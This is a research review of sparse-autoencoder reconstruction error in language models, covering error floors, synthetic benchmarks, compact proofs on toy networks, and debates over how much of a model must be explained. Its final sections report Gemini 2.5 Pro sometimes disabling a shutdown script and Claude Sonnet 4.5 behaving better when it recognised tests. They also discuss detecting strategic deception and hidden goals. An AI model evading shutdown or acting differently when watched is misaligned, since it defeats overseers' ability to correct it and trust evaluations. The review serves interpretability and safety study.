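The predictor explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the SAE's error, and less for wider dictionaries. It found more than shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be too short (by about 10% in Gemma Scope). If it had found only shrinkage, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. The predictor apparently also found whole groups of directions that the SAE mostly fails to reconstruct.

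Small and larger SAEs largely reconstruct the same tokens badly. Multiplying the small SAE's errors by a single number predicted most of the variation in the larger one's errors. This helps researchers forecast how well a larger dictionary will do, but it fits poorly with the simplest version of the long-tail view, in which a larger dictionary would eliminate the errors on some tokens and leave the errors on others unchanged.

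### What "nonlinear error" means

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest of $e$ the nonlinear error. At layer 20, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the activations' total variance however wide the dictionary was. Together with their fitted curve, this splits the error into three parts:

| Latents | Total error | Shrinks as the dictionary grows | Constant, linear | Constant, nonlinear |
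|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.31 | 0.126 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

They interpret the shrinking part as features that larger dictionaries would find. As dictionary size increased, the nonlinear part also stayed roughly constant at a middle layer of the smaller Gemma model, but it fell somewhat at the other layers they examined.

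The name "nonlinear error" suggests that the network stores something in a nonlinear form, but the definition doesn't imply this. Since $e = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$, the nonlinear error is

$$e - Bx = (I - B)\,x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) ,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The right-hand side is the difference between the SAE's output and its best linear approximation. The measure therefore describes how nonlinear the SAE is. An SAE that returned the same vector for every input would explain nothing, yet its nonlinear error would be zero.

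Features that an SAE misses can produce nonlinear error even if each one is an ordinary direction. Suppose an SAE perfectly reconstructs features that hold a share $p$ of the variance and misses the rest, and suppose the two groups are independent of each other and each is spread evenly over all directions. The best linear prediction of the missing part from the activation $x$ is $(1-p)\,x$, which leaves a share $p(1-p)$ of the total variance as nonlinear error. At $p = 0.5$ that is 25%, all of it due to the SAE's nonlinear separation of the two groups.

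Engels and colleagues saw this pattern in artificial data. They added up random directions, removed some of them to imitate an incomplete dictionary, and found that the unexplained share rose and then fell, like the curve $p(1-p)$. They had expected a flat line, which they did get when they built the data from an SAE's own latents, which share some of the structure of real features. The split therefore seems to work on fairly realistic data, but it depends on how the missing features lie relative to the learned ones.

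Regardless of the above, the nonlinear error is part of the total error, so if it stayed at 12% indefinitely, no SAE of this kind could have a total error below 12%. Whether it would stay there is as uncertain as the fitted constant.

### Two kinds of error compared

If the linear part consists mostly of missing features and the nonlinear part does not, the linear part should be easier for a new SAE to learn. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each part of the error left by a 16-thousand-latent dictionary, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear part. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted when latents were active more accurately for the linear part's SAE, by about five percentage points.

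Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of it, so this error has considerable structure. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation, which again suggests that it contains fewer missing features but doesn't rule them out.

The researchers then measured how much each part of the error matters for the model's predictions by feeding the model the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each addition recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more than expected for the linear part. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes the model's predictions worse. This doesn't mean the network stores useful information there, because restoring this part may simply undo the SAE's mistakes.

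They also tried to shrink the nonlinear error. An SAE's encoder chooses its latents in a single step, so a better choice might exist within the same dictionary. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that builds up a combination of latents for each activation, and allowed it the same number of active latents. The total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. Choosing latents badly therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, although gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination.

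Information from elsewhere in the network helped more. The reconstructions of the preceding attention layer, MLP layer and residual stream each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own output predicted half, but that result is hard to interpret because the definition of the nonlinear error includes that output. Most of each part of the error remained unexplained.

### The dense-component hypothesis

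To account for these results, Engels and colleagues propose that only some of an activation is a sum of sparse features. The rest is dense, meaning that it is present on most tokens and takes up too many dimensions for a few latents to represent. An SAE's error then has three sources:

$$e = \text{dense part} + \text{missing features} + \text{the SAE's own mistakes} .$$

The mistakes include latents that point in slightly wrong directions or have the wrong strength. As a dictionary grows, fewer features are missing from it. If the other two terms stay about the same, the error levels off.

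To test whether their split could separate the two sources of error, the researchers used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since all the features in them are known. They added noise to these activations to stand in for the dense part, and noise to the SAE's output to stand in for its mistakes. The constant linear error had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and the nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the output. The cross-correlations were only 0.10 and 0.14.

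If the real activations behave the same way, about two thirds of the 19% floor comes from mistakes by the SAE and one third from a dense part of the activations. This would favor the view that the methods are immature. But the calculation with $p(1-p)$ is a reason for caution, since some of the apparent mistakes could be missing features.

A dense part of the error could be noise or could have a simple meaning. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found latents that were active on a large share of tokens. One, active on about 40%, activated more strongly later in the text, and another, active on about 35%, activated more strongly near the beginning. Both seemed to represent position, and the limit on how many latents can be active at once probably kept them from being active more often. Every token has a position, so a sparse dictionary must either keep latents for position active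 all the time or leave some position information in the error, where a person could still describe it in one sentence.

In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) returns to this idea and hypothesizes that the directions SAEs miss contain inherently dense features. Engels also reduced the loss added by inserting an SAE without changing the SAE itself. Retraining the surrounding language model to match the original model's predictions removed 30% to 55% of the added loss.

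Nanda proposed a similar remedy for ablation scores. The same doubt applies, since the retrained layers may have learned to recover information that the SAE dropped. Even so, after retraining, the same reconstruction error can do much less harm to the model's predictions.

### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". When he inserted SAE reconstructions into a language model, its loss rose more, often several times more, than when he moved the activations the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs were losing the information the model's predictions depended on most.

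The choice of random direction mattered. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a direction picked at random from the whole space mostly points where they hardly vary, so a language model may largely ignore a change along it. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, used a more realistic baseline, in which each activation was moved along the difference between two real activations. The unusual harm disappeared with this baseline.

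Against the better baseline, SAE errors look ordinary because they do about as much damage as any realistic change of the same size. They still do more damage than random noise, so researchers can't dismiss them as interference that doesn't affect the network's output. This comparison makes the error remaining at the floor less alarming, but doesn't reduce it.

### Curvature as a source of the floor

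Zaher and colleagues did the most detailed follow-up on the floor, comparing 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a floor, but six layers have more. Within each model, the fitted floor was higher at layers where the activations lay on a more curved surface with more dimensions.

Three layers per model is a small sample, and curvature and dimension tend to rise together. The researchers therefore made 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, varying curvature and dimension independently, and trained SAEs with 32 active latents on each. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error. On surfaces with seven or more dimensions, dimension explained most of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the widest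 SAEs' error, compared with 23% for dimension alone.

These results suggest that the error could come from curvature instead of noise. A few latents can only represent a flat patch, so they miss the parts of a curved surface that bend away from it. This could leave an error even if the activations were structured and noise-free, and a dictionary that allowed for curved features might remove it.

This error seems to have no floor, even with a fixed number of active latents, although Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that some of it would remain in an infinitely wide SAE. As latents crowd together on the surface, the patches between them get smaller and the gap shrinks to nothing, but very slowly. On a smooth 20-dimensional surface with $n$ latents, the distance between neighboring latents falls as $n^{-1/20}$. The gap is proportional to the square of that distance, and the squared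 error is proportional to $n^{-4/20}$, so halving the squared error would take about 32 times as many latents. At the six Gemma layers, the estimated number of dimensions was between 15 and 26.

Their main, more cautious conclusion is that wider dictionaries reduce the error only slowly over the range anyone can train, and that nobody yet knows whether the error has a floor. A few tokens with unusually large activations can also distort average errors in Gemma Scope, so the researchers left out the 5% of tokens with the highest relative errors and the 5% with the lowest.

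### How to tell a real floor from a limit of the method

Zaher and colleagues call for SAEs at more widths, each trained until it stops improving. This would prevent undertraining, but width alone may not settle whether the error has a floor. With 16 million latents, the formula with a constant predicts an error of 0.200 for Gemma, and the one without predicts 0.192. Small differences in training could hide a gap of that size. The gap becomes clear only at around a billion latents.

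Changing the method would be more informative. Researchers could fully train several kinds of dictionary on the same activations, with the same number of active latents. One could be an ordinary SAE, another could add a small dense channel next to its latents, as Engels and colleagues suggest, and a third could represent curved features directly. The dense channel would have to be narrow, because a full-sized one could copy the whole activation and explain nothing. As a check, researchers could add a known amount of noise to the activations, which should raise the fitted constant by a predictable amount.

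If dense features cause part of the floor, a narrow dense channel should remove most of the constant linear error, which is about six points at Gemma's layer 20, and leave the other twelve points. If curvature is the main cause, the third dictionary should reduce the error much further. Either result would mean that the original floor was a limit of ordinary SAEs. The case for a real floor would be strongest if all the dictionaries leveled off at the same error and left the same directions unexplained on the same tokens, and if the model predicted text worse without those directions. Even then, the unexplained part might be a very long list of details rather than a computation that has no shortcut.

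## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't tell from a dictionary's error alone whether it comes from the dictionary or the model. They can instead test their methods on cases they already understand. If a case has a short, complete description and a method still leaves part of it unexplained, the gap comes from the method.

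Artificial activations are the best-understood cases, because researchers choose every feature themselves. They may know exactly what task a trained network performs without knowing how it does so.

### Artificial activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made activations that fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly. They picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect SAE would have one latent for each direction.

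When all the features fired equally often, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions (cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, found 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think its stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

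They also tried a heavy-tailed version, in which the most common features fired about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

It is tempting to blame the remaining 29% on the rare features, but the numbers don't support this. The firing rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common share $q$ of the features accounts for a share of about

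$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all firings, and for roughly the same share of the variance. If TopK found the most common 43%, it had the features behind nearly 99% of the firings and still left 29% of the variance unexplained. The other types had features behind only 50–59% of the firings but explained 71% of the variance. Some of their reconstruction must therefore have come from latents that didn't match any feature.

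Interference is a likely cause of TopK's error. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1, and an encoder measures each feature by how far the activation extends in its direction. The 19 or 20 other active features then add a random error of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ to each reading. The reading for an active feature averages 1, but about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features also have readings above 1 by chance. An encoder that selects features in a single step therefore can't reliably find the right 20, even with a perfect dictionary.

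A slower search for the sparsest combination of active features might do better than a single linear map. In the theory that Shi and colleagues review, a linear map that can read back every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features, while the search needs a number that grows only slightly faster than the number of active features.

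Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder because real features are correlated, but they may be easier in one respect. The researchers also trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, 160 of them active at a time. The same calculation for this SAE gives about 5 false readings for 160 active features, compared with 40 for 20 in the artificial data. The artificial data show that SAEs can create a large residue by themselves, but not that they create one of this size in language models.

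### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a less crowded and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active. By the calculation above, almost no inactive feature would read as high as a typical active one. The features also depend on one another. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, could fire only when the "dog" feature did, and the "dog" and "bird" features could not fire together.

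The researchers scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. Its precision is the share of its firings that are correct, its recall is the share of the feature's firings that it catches, and its F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labeled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not separate out.

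The comparison is a little unfair to the SAEs, which had no labels and only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made them narrow because SAEs for language models probably always have fewer latents than the model has features. Training a narrow SAE for low error encourages it to mix several features in one latent. Even so, nonlinear features can't explain the shortfall, because this benchmark has none.

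Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of their dictionary, matched the features best despite relatively large reconstruction errors. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the smallest errors but matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features even worse. They apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to lower their error.

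A more powerful search for latents is therefore not enough, and choosing a dictionary by its residue alone would have led to a bad choice here. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the benchmark to test other scores, by comparing trained SAEs with a perfect dictionary made from the true features and with damaged ones whose weights are random or shuffled. A useful score should rank the perfect dictionary first and the damaged ones last.

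### Chess and Othello

Networks trained on board games learn their own features, but researchers still know a lot about what those features should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small transformers that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations.

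With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, 768 yes-or-no facts describe a chess position. One of them is whether there is a white knight on f3. Karvonen and colleagues used two measures:

- For coverage, they found the latent that best detected each fact and averaged the F1 scores.
- For board reconstruction, they took every latent that was at least 95% precise for some fact, used these latents together to predict the whole board, and calculated the F1 score of the prediction.

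| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAEs on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The low coverage is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the list of facts, and the network may divide up the board differently. For example, a latent might respond to a castled king with three pawns in front of it. It would be a reliable sign of all four facts, but it would miss most positions in which only one of them was true. It would therefore score badly on coverage, even though it would help to reconstruct the board and might be exactly the feature the network uses.

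The SAEs' lower reconstruction score, 0.85 against 0.98 for the probes, is better evidence that the SAEs lose information, because the probes read the same activations. But the test excluded latents that were less than 95% precise, so some of that information could still be in them.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents. The two sizes scored equally well on loss recovered at a given sparsity, but the larger SAEs scored better on the board measures. In this case, loss recovered did not reflect a real improvement in the explanation.

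### Random networks and random dictionaries

On board games, SAEs fail when the network has learned nothing, as they should. On ordinary text, the difference between trained and untrained networks is much less clear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model then wrote descriptions of the latents, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted when each latent was active.

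In many settings, the descriptions and reconstructions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap in description scores between the two was wider for the smallest models than for larger ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the description scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network still responds to the same word in a consistent way, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. The SAEs for random networks may describe them accurately, but a small residue and readable latents don't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Heap and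 colleagues suggest that board games give a different result because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that methods including probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It compares these results to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and argues for testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

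Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in the normal way, and others with one part fixed at its random starting values:

| Dictionary | Variance unexplained | Detecting concepts with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 15% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 22% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 43% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
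| Encoder fixed at random | 53% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column of scores is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, where guessing would score 0.50. The last column measures whether changing latents can make the model output that Paris is in Japan without also changing, for example, its answer about which language Parisians speak. Descriptions of latents scored 0.88 when the directions were kept close to random and 0.90 with full training.

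Fully trained SAEs often outperform the random baselines, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say the two match. Fixing the directions nearly triples the unexplained variance. Across their models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of concept detection and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

The directions "kept close to random" could also move considerably, since they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts along a random direction $r$, at right angles to a true feature $f$, can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. But when the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, unexplained variance rose to 31%, while the detection score fell by only 0.02 and the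 editing score by 0.05. Common tests of whether latents are useful are therefore weak evidence that their directions are right.

### Proving that a small network is accurate

For a very small network, researchers can test an explanation by using it in a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

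In these networks, the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. Even if the other three numbers are all 1 lower, the largest gets about 53% of the attention.

To prove how accurate a network is without understanding it, one can run it on all 16.8 million sequences. An explanation makes the proof shorter by reducing the number of cases to check. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that combine them. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst:

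| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention to group small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two proofs differ in how they add up worst cases. The cruder one may assume that a number is 10 when calculating one effect and 50 when calculating another, although it can't be both.

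A guarantee of 70.2% means that the explanation isn't good enough to rule out mistakes on the other 29.8% of sequences with a proof of that length, though the network may still get them right. The guarantee can therefore be used to grade explanations. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This was very nearly true of all the networks, and the guarantees tended to be tighter for those where it was closer to true, even when the proofs were the same length. Unlike a loss-recovered score, the grade doesn't depend on a choice of ablation, because the proof always uses the worst possible replacement.

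### Small errors without structure

The strictness of these proofs also causes their main problem. A network's attention depends on several matrices multiplied together. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by replacing each matrix with a simple pattern plus a small error. The errors had no evident structure, so the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

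Suppose we add up 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The total is typically about 1 in size, because most of the errors cancel. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total as large as 100.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If they are right, these errors would be a small, concrete example of the third view of the residue. Anyone can confirm that the errors are harmless by multiplying out the matrices, but no shorter argument would show it. This is speculation, and it concerns a very strict standard. Other leftover parts hardly matter in practice. For example, average accuracy was 99.93% with the effect of the numbers' positions on attention removed. That part would count as irrelevant in an ablation test, but a proof has to bound its effect. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing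 worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

Some small networks can be turned into readable programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update a small memory. Their method produced working Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks. Its failure on the other 30 is weak evidence that those networks can't be reduced to programs, since these were also algorithmic tasks that a network could learn.

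Researchers have also tried to fully explain small networks by hand, including the parenthesis classifier that Redwood studied and networks that do modular addition (as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks the field is still far from fully understanding even slightly complicated networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects test cases with 8 to 1,408 parameters.

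ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without sampling its answers. In practice, ARC checks whether the estimate is as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Full understanding is a higher standard, which requires that the explanation leave no more bits of coincidence unexplained than training needed to select the network.

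The networks ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that its answer always depends on the sign of

$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1 ,$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which neurons are active. In the cases where mistakes are possible, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$. This gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Checking the weights and comparing the coefficients involves about 40 bits of coincidence. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that many, so it considers this network fully understood.

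A 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input is right 98.5% of the time. ARC more or less understands it, after using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

The next network ARC worked on seriously has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands part of it. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. Three others calculate how far the latest number falls below a maximum, and for two of them that maximum ignores one particular earlier position. Maximums that ignore one position are useful for the task because, if each position is ignored in turn, the smallest resulting maximum is the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, ignoring the 9 leaves a maximum of 7, while ignoring either of the others leaves 9. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

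But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections to analyze this way, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. The approximations were also less accurate for more complicated neurons. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

Outside researchers have since described more of the network, including four neurons whose activity is mostly determined by the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. One researcher found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so the unexplained neurons also contribute to its performance.

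The unexplained part can't be a long tail of facts about the world, because the network contains no such facts. A complete description of the network is also short, since all 432 numbers would fit on a page. Researchers still lack an argument that leads from those numbers to the network's accuracy. The methods could still be at fault, but the case against them is weaker than in the tests with artificial activations, where the researchers knew that a perfect explanation existed. They know a short program for this task, but the trained network makes mistakes that the program doesn't, and may work in a different way.

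### From toy cases to language models

ARC argues that because large language models can easily do these tasks, understanding the tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain everything. But a language model may find the second-largest number by a different method that could be easier to follow. A network with only 16 neurons may have to use each neuron for several purposes, while a larger network can use separate neurons for each purpose. Training also affects how easy a network is to understand, as the smaller circuits in weight-sparse transformers show.

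Other problems could get worse in larger networks. For the smallest network, ARC checked every region of inputs in which the same neurons are active, and the number of these regions grows exponentially with depth. Unstructured errors also have more chances to compound in a deep network, and Gross and colleagues could not bound them even in networks with only one layer.

The artificial activations contain only linear features, but real activations may also contain curved or dense ones. An SAE that passed every synthetic test could therefore still leave part of a language model's activations unexplained.

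## How much must be explained before the rest can be ignored

Some of a model's performance will probably remain unexplained, so researchers need to know how small that part must be before they can safely ignore it. This was a central dispute in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought researchers might need to explain about 99% of a large model's performance. Neel Nanda doubted they would need to explain nearly that much.

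### The argument for 99%

Language models achieve most of their reduction in loss by doing easy things, such as following basic syntax. Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small, a very weak model, already achieves most of the reduction in loss between a mean-ablated model and GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 smarter than GPT-2.

Some invented losses show the problem. A baseline that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 7.0, a weak model has 3.3, and a strong model has 2.0. An explanation of the strong model that gives a loss of 3.3 recovers

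$$\frac{7.0 - 3.3}{7.0 - 2.0} = 74\% .$$

Its predictions are no better than the weak model's, so it may describe only what the weak model also does.

Greenblatt's 99% comes from comparing two models that are much closer together. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% would take GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers. On the invented scale, that puts the older model at a loss of 2.1:

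| Loss recovered | Loss | Share of the advantage over the weak model (3.3) | Share of the advantage over the close rival (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 3.30 | 0% | none |
| 90% | 2.50 | 62% | none |
| 98% | 2.10 | 92% | 0% |
| 99% | 2.05 | 96% | 50% |
| 99.8% | 2.01 | 99% | 90% |

Even at 99%, an explanation misses half of the difference between the strong model and its close rival. The last row shows why explanations might need "many nines of reliability", as Shlegeris suggested.

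Nanda asked whether researchers could score explanations by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they cover. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the original measure, which is true because each row of the table describes a single explanation. The rescaled figure is still more useful to report, because readers will recognize 0% as a poor result.

Greenblatt worried that an explanation recovering 90% might cover only things that were never a safety concern. He granted that it might happen to cover some of what is special about GPT-4. An explanation that gets basic grammar wrong could still include a rare and dangerous ability, but no one can tell from the score whether it does.

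### A few crucial predictions

Nanda called this a compelling point but argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. He cited the quantization study, which, as he recalled, found that larger models improved more by predicting additional tokens with almost no loss than by doing slightly better on every token. That study used models much smaller than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

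If he is right, the bar depends on where researchers measure. Suppose the strong model's average advantage of 0.1 comes entirely from one token in 20. On those tokens, the strong model has a loss of 0.5, the older one has 2.5, and the baseline still has 7.0. An explanation then beats the older model on those tokens once it recovers

$$\frac{7.0 - 2.5}{7.0 - 0.5} \approx 69\% ,$$

instead of 98% on all text.

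This works only if researchers know which predictions to look at. For a known ability, they can compare the two models. Greenblatt gave the example of interview-level programming problems. GPT-4 solved about 50% of them and GPT-3.5 about 20%, so an explanation that could solve 40% would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacked. But he expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as explaining 98% of performance on ordinary text, because so much of the model is involved in programming.

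Shlegeris proposed a similar test. Researchers would add an explanation derived from a large model to a small one and see whether the small model got 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a task it had been bad at. He and Greenblatt expected this to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either. Researchers wouldn't know which predictions to compare for a hidden ability.

Nanda also replied that ablation damage could keep even a correct explanation from scoring 99%. Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model to reduce this problem. Ablation damage is a good reason not to reject an explanation just because it scores 80%, but it doesn't show that the missing 20% is harmless. Nanda agreed that a different algorithm hidden in the unexplained part would be very bad.

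The two sides disagreed less than one would think from their numbers. Nanda thought researchers would need something like 99.9% for enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive. He was pessimistic about reaching that figure because he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. He wanted to use interpretability for other things, where explaining an important part might be enough.

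### Judging explanations by what they make possible

Nanda now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which has given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team explained why in late 2025 in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. It thinks that interpretability's practical successes so far came from very incomplete understanding, and that more researchers should work directly on problems that matter for safety. But it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time, and it doesn't want all work on them to stop.

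The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete problems on today's models that have a clear measure of success and stand in for a more distant goal. Success on a proxy task should make researchers believe they are closer to that goal. The team argues that reconstruction error fails this test. Zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody knows what a researcher can do with an SAE at one level of error but not at a slightly higher one.

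The team learned this from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower error at a given sparsity, but this told it little about whether SAEs were useful. Practical tasks told it more:

- The team expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to be more robust than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. By and large, they weren't.
- SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.
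- They didn't beat simple steering, in which researchers add or subtract one direction in the activations, at making a model behave as if nobody were testing it.

The residue may partly explain the first result. An ordinary probe can use everything in an activation, while a probe on latents can't use anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The team doesn't say how much of the shortfall this caused.

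SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. SAEs also helped researchers extract a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The team therefore still considers SAEs powerful for discovery. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

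In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team steered the model by subtracting a direction for this awareness, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this case to argue for testing research against concrete tasks. The team discovered that the 0% was misleading without having to explain most of the model. But the steering only partly removed the awareness, so the 8% doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test at all.

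The team didn't always need to look inside a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told it would shut down before finishing a set of math problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. A complete account of the network would have included the cause, but the team could test their explanation with a clearer prompt.

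Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team notes that a lie detector that catches a model only when it thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Lindsey, whose work the team admires, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but is wary of focusing on them during the research. Some readers objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and the team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity.

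Leo Gao argues for trying to understand networks completely, partly in response to this shift. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small clue, and together the clues can mislead. He likens complete understanding to using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and can expose several false assumptions at once. He expects this advantage to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behavior, as when a model may only be pretending to cooperate.

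Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working than those who found it by trial and error.

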